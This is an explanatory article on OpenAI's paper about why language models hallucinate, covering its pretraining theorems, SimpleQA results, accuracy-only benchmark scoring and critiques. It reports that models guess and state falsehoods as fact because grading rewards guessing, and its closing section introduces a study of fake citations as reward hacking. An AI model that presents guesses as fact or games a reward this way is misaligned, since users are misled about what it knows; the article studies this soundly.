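# OpenAI's paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" and the argument that accuracy scoring rewards guessing

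## The paper, its two versions and how OpenAI presented it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated as fact. In September 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, all then at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology released "Why Language Models Hallucinate", which gives two reasons for hallucinations. The first stage of training teaches a model to imitate text, and such a model will get some facts wrong even if all its training text is true, because some facts appear too rarely to form a pattern. Later training could correct this, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits it does not know.

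The paper's opening example is Kalai's birthday. The authors asked a language model for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. OpenAI's blog post announcing the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports the same failure with the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation, where all three answers were wrong. A random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on a test that counts only right answers, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know", which always earns zero.

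### Basic concepts

Kalai and his co-authors use "hallucination" to mean any plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. The term covers falsehoods the model copied from a bad web page as well as ones it made up. It excludes gibberish, which nobody would believe, and fiction that a user asked for.

Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text to predict each next word from the words before it. This produces a base model, which is a very good autocomplete system. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and, ideally, doesn't answer when it lacks the information. OpenAI's post uses an analogy to explain why pretraining leaves errors behind. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labeled photographs. But if the labels were the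 pets' birthdays, even the most advanced program couldn't learn to predict a new pet's birthday, because the photograph has nothing to do with the date. Similarly, a model can learn spelling from patterns in text but can't predict one-off facts that way.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. The usual score is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. An abstention is a response that gives no answer, such as "I don't know". Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer.

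Calibration is usually illustrated with a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. She can be calibrated without being well informed. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts are of little use for planning a particular day. A language model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often those outcomes occur. Such a model can still hallucinate, because it may give a date only a 1-in-365 chance of being right and state it anyway. Calibration provides the information needed to decide when to abstain, but a model may not act on that information.

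### From the 2025 preprint to the 2026 Nature article

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* grew out of a 2024 paper in which Kalai and Vempala argued that calibrated language models must hallucinate. That paper used a simpler setting, with no user questions and no option to abstain. *Nature* received the new manuscript on 1 July 2025. It first appeared publicly as a preprint on 4 September, and OpenAI published a post with the same title the next day. *Nature* accepted a revised version on 15 April 2026, published it online on 22 April and printed it on 28 May.

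Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave the revised version a narrower title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which points to one cause, the way the field scores its models, rather than promising a general explanation. They kept the mathematics of pretraining with few changes but renumbered it. The preprint's Theorem 1, for example, is Theorem 2 in the Nature article.

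The revised version also no longer opens with the example of a researcher's birthday. In its new example, from November 2025, the authors asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three searched the web, and none asked for context, as a careful human assistant would with an unfamiliar abbreviation. This is a fairer example than the birthday because the guild's name is public knowledge and products from three companies all got it wrong.

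The 2026 Nature article renames and broadens the remedy proposed in the 2025 preprint. In the preprint, the authors called for "explicit confidence targets", which meant that each test question would specify how sure the model must be before answering and the penalty for a mistake. In the article, they call for "open rubrics", a term for any question that specifies how errors and abstentions are scored. This includes ordinary accuracy scoring, as long as the question states it openly and invites a best guess. The article also corrects an arithmetic slip. The preprint gave a penalty of 2 points per error for a model that should answer only when more than 75% sure, but the authors' formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3.

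The largest addition in the Nature article is an experiment. The preprint had theorems, an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but no test of the remedy. Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic with and without a simple method for catching hallucinations, to see which style of scoring would favour adopting the method.

### SimpleQA

Both the experiment and OpenAI's post use SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in October 2024 with *Introducing SimpleQA*. It contains 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

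SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how human trainers wrote each question and then looked at four responses from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four was wrong, the trainer had to write a different question. Because of this selection, an error rate on SimpleQA does not show how often a model errs in everyday use. A second trainer answered every question independently, and the team kept only the questions on which both trainers agreed. The team estimated from a further check of 1,000 questions that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

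Another language model grades each answer as one of three things: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Distinguishing the last two takes some judgement. For example, a model asked which Dutch player scored in a certain match might name the right player and add that it thinks a teammate scored too, but isn't sure. Wei and colleagues mark that as incorrect. Under the grading instructions of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, a hedged response that offers several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. Reported error rates therefore depend partly on the grader's instructions.

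SimpleQA was designed to measure more than accuracy. Wei and colleagues wanted models to abstain when they were not confident, and their first results show why accuracy alone is misleading. GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 28.9% right but 36.1% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The team discussed scoring that subtracts points for errors, and thanked Kalai for pointing out that their other summary score could still reward guessing. OpenAI had therefore published a main part of the 2025 preprint's argument ten months earlier.

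### The comparison in OpenAI's post

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four weeks before the preprint, and writes in its post about the paper that GPT-5 has "significantly fewer hallucinations especially when reasoning, but they still occur". As evidence, it compares the SimpleQA results of two small models, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which belongs to the GPT-5 family, and its predecessor o4-mini. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document that accompanied the launch, which also has results for five other models. None of the seven models had web access.

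| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 (predecessor of gpt-5-thinking) | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o (predecessor of gpt-5-main) | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |

o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting even a twentieth of a point for each error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a full point subtracted per error, both models would score below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them.

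The comparison illustrates the point, but the two models may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they guess. Kalai and colleagues later ran a cleaner test for the Nature article, where the newer model is called GPT-5-mini. With the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and left 2.6% unanswered. They then told both models that errors carried no penalty and that a best guess was welcome. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose to 76.7%. Only the instruction had changed, not what the model knew. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, but judged by accuracy alone, the model looks better when it guesses.

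The choice of pair also makes OpenAI's newer product look better. The gap between the full-size models is much smaller, with gpt-5-thinking wrong on 40% of the questions and o3 on 46%. OpenAI calls this a "slight improvement" in the card. Only the two smallest GPT-5 models abstained often on this benchmark, but a reader who saw just the blog post could easily conclude that GPT-5 as a whole had learned to say "I don't know".

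Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and the Nature article lists this as a competing interest. Zhang has since moved to Isara Laboratories, and Vempala declares no competing interest. OpenAI's involvement matters little for the theorems, which anyone can check, or for the experiment, whose code is public. It matters more for the framing, because the paper attributes the persistence of hallucinations to how the whole field scores models, and that explanation is convenient for a company whose chatbot hallucinates.

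### Other hallucination figures for GPT-5

The headline claims about GPT-5 rest on different measurements, all from 2025. OpenAI gave the models prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, let them browse the web, and used another language model to check their responses for factual errors. A chart from the system card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's factual claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3, a fall of 65%. For gpt-5-main the figure was 9.6%, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, a fall of 26%. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, and from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 11.6% for gpt-5-main.

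Human checkers agreed with the automatic grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 was wider still on public sets of prompts that call for longer factual answers, such as biographies. With browsing enabled, OpenAI reports average hallucination rates of 0.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 4.5% to 5.7% for o3. o3 was also the grader in that test.

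These are large improvements, but they provide little evidence about the paper's argument. A model that can browse may make fewer errors because it looks things up, and the figures do not separate this effect from that of greater caution. "Hallucination rate" also has two meanings in the card. For conversations it is the share of claims that are false, and for SimpleQA it is the share of questions answered wrongly, so the same model can have rates of 4.5% and 40%.

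The GPT-5 numbers are also more than a year old. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported 4.2% for that model on an internal hallucination benchmark and 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That benchmark appears to measure false claims a model makes about its own capabilities, which is a reason not to read the three sets of figures as one trend.

### The misconceptions OpenAI rejects, and a concession

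OpenAI ends the post with five beliefs about hallucination that it considers wrong. One is that hallucinations will vanish once models become accurate enough. OpenAI replies that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find, whatever its size and however well it searches. Another is that hallucinations are inevitable, to which OpenAI replies that a model can always abstain. That is true, but it is hard to build a model that abstains only when necessary. The preprint describes a program that never hallucinates because it answers only a fixed list of questions and calculations and responds "I don't know" to everything else, but few people would find such a program useful.

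The company also denies that only large models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinations. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The SimpleQA results fit this argument, since the smallest GPT-5 models abstained most, though they still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

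OpenAI rejects the view that hallucinations are a mysterious glitch and asserts that the statistical mechanisms behind them are now understood. This is the boldest of its five replies. The paper has a theorem about pretraining, but its claim that scoring makes hallucinations persist has weaker support, from an argument about incentives and a survey of ten benchmarks. The last belief OpenAI addresses is that the field just needs a good hallucination test. The company answers that one such test has little effect against hundreds of others that reward guessing, so the main benchmarks have to change.

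Earlier in the post, OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark score can affect a model only if developers consider it when choosing training data, methods and finished models. How strongly scores influence those choices remains an empirical question, and OpenAI's own example is mixed evidence, because the company released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored two points lower on accuracy than the model it replaced.

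## Why pretraining produces false statements

"Why Language Models Hallucinate," a 2025 preprint from OpenAI, argues that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. This isn't obvious, because some possible models never err, such as one that always responds "I don't know" or one that repeats random documents from its training data. The preprint excludes both because they fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text the model has not seen. It therefore has to prove that a model that does this well will make errors.

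### From writing responses to judging them

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" bases its proof on a connection between writing a response and judging whether a response is valid. For each prompt c, it divides all plausible responses into a valid set V_c and an error set E_c. If the prompt asks for someone's birthday, V_c contains the right date and "I don't know", and E_c contains the other 364 dates. The Is-It-Valid problem is to tell valid responses from errors in a mixture where half the examples are responses from the training text, which are all valid, and half are errors picked at random.

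Kalai and colleagues use the base model as the classifier for this task. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. For birthdays, the cutoff is 1/364. A model that has learned the date gives it a probability close to 1, so the classifier accepts it. A model that has learned nothing about the date gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one.

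Whenever the classifier is wrong, the model also makes errors when it writes. Suppose the classifier accepts a wrong response. The model then produces that response with a probability above 1/|E|, while the response makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the Is-It-Valid examples, so the mistake counts at least twice as much in writing as in judging. Now suppose the classifier rejects valid responses that make up a tenth of the training text, and so a twentieth of the examples. If the model is calibrated, it also gives about a tenth of its own probability to rejected responses. Each valid one can take up at most 1/|E| of that, and there are few of them, so nearly all of the tenth goes to errors. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives Theorem 2 of the Nature article:

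err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

Here err is the probability that the base model produces an error, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the classifier gets wrong. The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and for birthdays it is 2/364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the cutoff and the total that the training text gives them. Theorem 1 is the special case without prompts. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on whether it produces text one word at a time.

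### Why training keeps δ small

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to real text. Suppose we multiply the probability of every response above the cutoff by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. Kalai and his co-authors show that δ equals the rate at which the cross-entropy changes as this factor starts to move away from 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in one direction would lower the cross-entropy, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should finish pretraining with a small δ.

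A small δ is a weak requirement because δ compares totals at a single cutoff. A model that gave every possible response the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though its probabilities would not distinguish true responses from false ones. The preprint gives a chart for GPT-4 as evidence that real base models are calibrated. The model's confidence closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards preferred responses, but the match was worse afterwards. The chart covers multiple-choice questions, so it does not measure δ for free text.

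### A worked example

Suppose users ask a model for many people's birthdays, each equally often, and the training text always answers such questions with the right date. The model has learned the dates for 80% of these people. For the other 20%, it spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days.

The classifier rejects every date for that 20%, so its only errors there are the true dates. These make up a tenth of the Is-It-Valid examples, so err_iiv is 0.1. The model and the training text both have 80% of their probability above the cutoff, so δ is 0.

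| | Model guesses | Model says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| δ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lower bound on errors | 19.5% | below zero |
| Actual errors | 19.9% | 0% |

If the model says "I don't know" for these people instead, it makes no errors. The classifier still rejects their true birthdays, so err_iiv stays the same. But all of the model's probability is now above the cutoff, compared with 80% of the training text's, so δ rises to 0.2 and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. The model can therefore avoid errors by abstaining, but it is then less calibrated to the training text. Pretraining discourages this because a model that gives the true date no probability is very bad at predicting text that contains it.

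Kalai and his co-authors find that adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent false statements. A calibrated model answers "I don't know" about as often as that answer appears in its training text, and it guesses whenever the text would have contained an answer that the model never learned.

### The singleton rate

To use the bound, one needs an estimate of how often the model will meet a fact it hasn't learned. The authors provide one for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In their setting, chance picks the right answer to each prompt, independently of all the others. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. According to Theorem 3, any training method will, with a probability of at least 99%, produce a model with

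err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The idea comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only specimens of their species. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next butterfly has a 5% chance of belonging to a new species. Likewise, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how much is missing from it. The errors in Theorem 3 come from the facts that never appeared, so they can occur even if the model has memorized every fact that appeared once.

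In the article's supplement, Kalai and colleagues prove the theorem from the fact that training provides no information about the answer to an unseen question. The answer can therefore be treated as if it were picked at random after training. Whatever the classifier accepts or rejects, it is wrong on these questions half the time on average, and the factor of 2 in Theorem 2 doubles this, so the minimum error rate is the whole unseen share. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it sees and guesses evenly on the rest. Its error rate is close to this minimum, so a much higher minimum can't be proved from the same assumptions.

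"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a hypothetical example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This percentage, called the singleton rate, is a share of training examples rather than of people. If the data mentions 100 people's birthdays once each and another 100 people's birthdays nine times each, half of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

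The term containing N allows for chance variation in the sample. It is about 0.9 for ten thousand training examples, 0.12 for a million, and 0.015 for a hundred million. With ten thousand, the theorem is useless unless nearly every fact is a singleton.

Theorem 3 extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their example of an arbitrary fact was a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it writes. More data may not help, because in many natural collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows, and developers also remove duplicates from training data.

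The newer theorem, Theorem 3, also gives a stronger bound for questions with few possible answers. At 99% confidence, the older bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which leaves almost nothing of the bound, whereas Theorem 3 subtracts 2/364. But the older bound subtracts less for sampling luck, about 0.07 with ten thousand examples.

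### An empirical test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control fully. They started with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. Each fact in the training data, drawn from the film database IMDb, listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts repeated and trained each model on 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

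If every fact is a singleton, a 50% hallucination rate is consistent with the older bound only if miscalibration is also around 50%. Miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but Miao and Kearns write that they used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check it.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. They also repeated some of the training data to make the models less calibrated on purpose. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times at the end of training, the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40% and its miscalibration rose. That fits the theory, in which a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated. But with GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repetition at the end of training increased hallucinations,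 while repetition at the start reduced them by only 8% to 10%. The theory doesn't explain this difference.

In the *Nature* article, Kalai and his co-authors write that this work "largely corroborates" their result. The study supports the direction of the effect but not a precise rate for a modern base model, because its models were small and its biographies were random by design, as the theorem assumes. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026 and listed Kalai and Vempala as reviewers.

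### Errors from poor models

A classifier can also fail on facts that do follow a pattern, if the model cannot represent the pattern. The paper's example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. When a trigram model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" in "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", it has only the words "out of" to go on, so it treats both sentences alike. If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, and more data cannot help. This result is Corollary 1 of the Nature article and follows from Theorem 4, which covers multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain. Theorem 4 has no δ term, so giving up calibration does not help either.

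"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives letter counting as a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the paper assumes, the error came from how DeepSeek-V3 handled the word, not from missing information.

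The preprint also lists other causes that can contribute: falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in that text, and problems too hard for any computer to solve, such as breaking strong encryption.

### How far the result reaches

The bound is useful for groups of similar questions, but not for the full range of prompts a chatbot receives. It includes a fraction: the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of possible errors on any prompt. A yes/no question has only one possible error, so including even one makes the fraction at least 1 and the bound useless for the whole collection. Theorem 4 covers such questions, but it doesn't allow for abstention.

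Theorem 3 also assumes that facts are random and that each has only one phrasing. Real facts are rarely so arbitrary. A person's name is a clue to their nationality, and the year they finished school is a clue to their age, so a model can do better than treating every answer as equally likely. In the Nature article, Kalai and his coauthors expect more hallucinations when a fact has several phrasings, but they don't prove it. Kalai and Vempala were more cautious in their earlier paper, acknowledging that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower in the real world, for example if models hallucinate less when documents contain several facts.

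Invented references are the hardest case for the singleton explanation. Chatbots became notorious for citing books, articles and court cases that do not exist, and in 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting such cases. But real publications usually appear many times in training data, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references. The Nature article concedes this and suggests that poor models are the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

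That may well be right, but it weakens the theory as an explanation. If a model gets rare facts wrong because they are singletons and common facts wrong because the model is poor, then almost any pattern of errors fits the theory. The theory is testable only where someone can measure the singleton rate, or the difficulty of the Is-It-Valid problem, separately from the hallucinations.

### What "inevitable" means

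The theorems support the claim that a base model will make errors about arbitrary facts it has not seen if it is well calibrated to its training text. The preprint's heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models" is slightly too broad, since a base model that always abstained would make no errors. The inequality also holds for post-trained models, but their calibration error, δ, may be so large that it gives no useful minimum error rate. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

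Much of the coverage left out the condition. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported that "OpenAI says language models will always hallucinate", although OpenAI rejects that claim in its own post about the paper. *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a post from the university library IIT Library, also concludes that hallucinations are inevitable. It cites the preprint and an article headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws".

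Some theorists argue, on different grounds, that every language model must hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, number all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. They also use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it in every case, and any model that tries to solve it will be wrong about infinitely many programs.

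Both proofs are about failing to give the right answer, which is not the same as hallucinating. The first would count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and the second requires the model to say yes or no. Even infinitely many failures can be rare in practice if users seldom ask the questions that cause them. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) cites a paper by Suzuki and colleagues titled "Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible". Once a model may abstain, there is still a trade-off between avoiding errors and answering many questions, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) restates the computability argument in those terms.

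Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, pose a more direct challenge. Working in the framework of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, they prove that any model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate at least sometimes. Neither giving up calibration nor adding training data alone changes this.

The framework has an unusual definition of a fact. If the training data is a sample of Wikipedia, a fact is any statement found in Wikipedia, and anything else counts as a hallucination even if it is true. It also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts, so it does not cover statements a model could work out for itself, such as the answer to a new sum. For arbitrary facts, however, the result limits the exception in the worked example. Poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucinations, and a model that has not seen the answer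 still has to abstain to avoid them.

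## Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing, and whether this explains what models do

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing scores better than abstaining under binary grading, and they infer that this is why models still guess after post-training. The proof is hard to dispute, but the inference depends on how companies train and choose their models, and the evidence for it is mixed.

### The proof and its limits

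Observation 1 of the 2026 Nature article states that under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because an abstention always scores 0. If one of a finite number of possible answers is right, at least one of them must have a chance above 0 of being right, and its expected score equals that chance.

Accuracy scoring rewards guessing whenever a guess has any chance of being right, however small. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing can expect to score 25% by guessing and will score 0% by abstaining.

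The result doesn't apply to questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell. In one test of social bias, a model reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and is asked who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is "I don't know", so abstaining earns the point.

Observation 1 also concerns only whether a model answers, not how confidently. If a grader accepts "possibly 3 May, but I'm not sure" as correct, the hedge doesn't lower the score. Binary grading therefore rewards guessing, but it doesn't necessarily reward presenting a guess as fact, which is part of what makes a guess a hallucination.

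### The survey of ten benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them combine existing benchmarks. Stanford's HELM Capabilities has five and the Open LLM Leaderboard has six, but they share three, so there are eight in total. The other two have one benchmark each: SWE-bench, in which models fix problems in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

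Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a poor response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" rarely helps the user, so it may score lower than a response with hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the instructions and don't report testing it.

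Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This is useful, but it doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that got every question wrong and always gave its confidence as 0% would have perfect calibration.

The ten benchmarks seem a fair choice, since Google, OpenAI and Stanford's annual AI Index all report results on several of them. But ten is a small sample, and HELM as a whole has hundreds of tests, some of which give credit for "I don't know". A bigger problem is that most of the ten test mathematics, coding or reasoning rather than memory for facts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, points out in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that a model should never make up facts, but that in coding an attempt that might fail can still be useful. Binary grading is therefore easier to defend on SWE-bench than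 on a quiz. These benchmarks could explain invented birthdays only if a habit of guessing at mathematics or code carried over to factual questions.

Based on their survey, Kalai and colleagues also write that adding more hallucination tests "may not suffice". Suppose a model is unsure about 20% of the questions on each of ten benchmarks, and a quarter of its guesses on those questions are right. On each of the nine benchmarks with binary grading, guessing raises its score by 5 points. The tenth subtracts a point for every error, so guessing gains 5 points but loses 15, and the score falls by 10. The model's average still rises by 3.5 points, though a developer could reverse that by giving the tenth benchmark enough weight.

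### How scores could change a model

Benchmark scores affect a model only through developers' choices, and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers rely on scores throughout development, from choosing training data and model design to deciding which model to release. Suppose a team adds many examples of "I don't know" to its training data. The new model makes fewer errors but also gets fewer questions right, because it declines to answer some questions that the old model guessed correctly. If the team chooses by accuracy, it will drop the new data, and many decisions like this would produce a model that guesses.

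The experiment in the Nature article supports one step of this account, because a simple check for hallucinations lowered the accuracy of all four models. But the article gives no example of a company rejecting such a check because it lowered accuracy.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes this selection by developers from a more direct route, in which binary grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, giving one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Training makes the right answer more likely and the other responses less likely. Because an abstention can never earn the reward, the model learns over thousands of problems to always produce a number.

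Some evidence suggests that this habit spreads. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made a model more likely to call software tools it didn't have. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, though this figure comes from only two pairs of models.

The two routes call for different remedies. If the reward is the main cause, a company can change it privately, without any change to public leaderboards. Ravikumar considers benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary, since Ravikumar also acknowledges that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap.

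### Whether a model can tell that it doesn't know

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, must always produce a next word, so it never chooses between guessing and abstaining. In their view, its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge, so training could make it write "I don't know" more often but not teach it when to do so. They conclude that better benchmarks can't solve the problem. They propose a separate program, the Licensing Oracle, which checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces an abstention when a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

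The first point is weak because a transformer can produce the words "I don't know" as it can any others. The Licensing Oracle's success shows that outside checking can work where someone has built a suitable store of facts, but it doesn't show that other methods must fail. The rebuttal therefore depends on the claim that a model has no usable information about what it doesn't know, and two experiments contradict this.

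In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four possible answers each, and recorded its confidence as the probability it assigned to the answer it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, more often when its confidence had been low the first time. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or content did.

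The team tested whether confidence causes the decision by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, as it answered. The model abstained on 7.0% of questions when they pushed this activity toward the pattern for high-confidence questions, and on 66.5% when they pushed it the other way.

Models don't use this information very well, though. GPT-4o had a 90% chance of being more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Yet abstaining on more than half the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on just 4% of the questions, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

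Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar weakness in ten smaller models. They mixed ordinary questions with questions that have no definite answer and questions about passages that lacked the necessary information. For each one, they measured whether the model was more inclined to start answering or to start a phrase such as "I don't know". This preference differed clearly between answerable and unanswerable questions, but the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

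The team traced the decision to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers pushed toward answering, while those in later layers pushed toward abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small program trained to read these components' activity made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did.

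These results show that transformers can carry information about what they can't answer, and that altering this information changes their behavior. Better training could therefore help, as Kalai and colleagues expect. But neither experiment examined why training had left the models so inclined to answer, and a missing passage is a somewhat different problem from a forgotten fact.

### A study of fake citations

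*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tried to separate two possible causes of fake citations, lack of knowledge and incentive. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while failing at what the measure is meant to capture. A model might win approval for citing sources that nobody checks. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before running any models.

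The study used 900 questions about US federal court cases, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works that few people cite, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi tested twelve versions of open-weight models, from three model families at four stages each: the base model, the model after training to imitate example responses, the model after training on people's preferences, and the final release.

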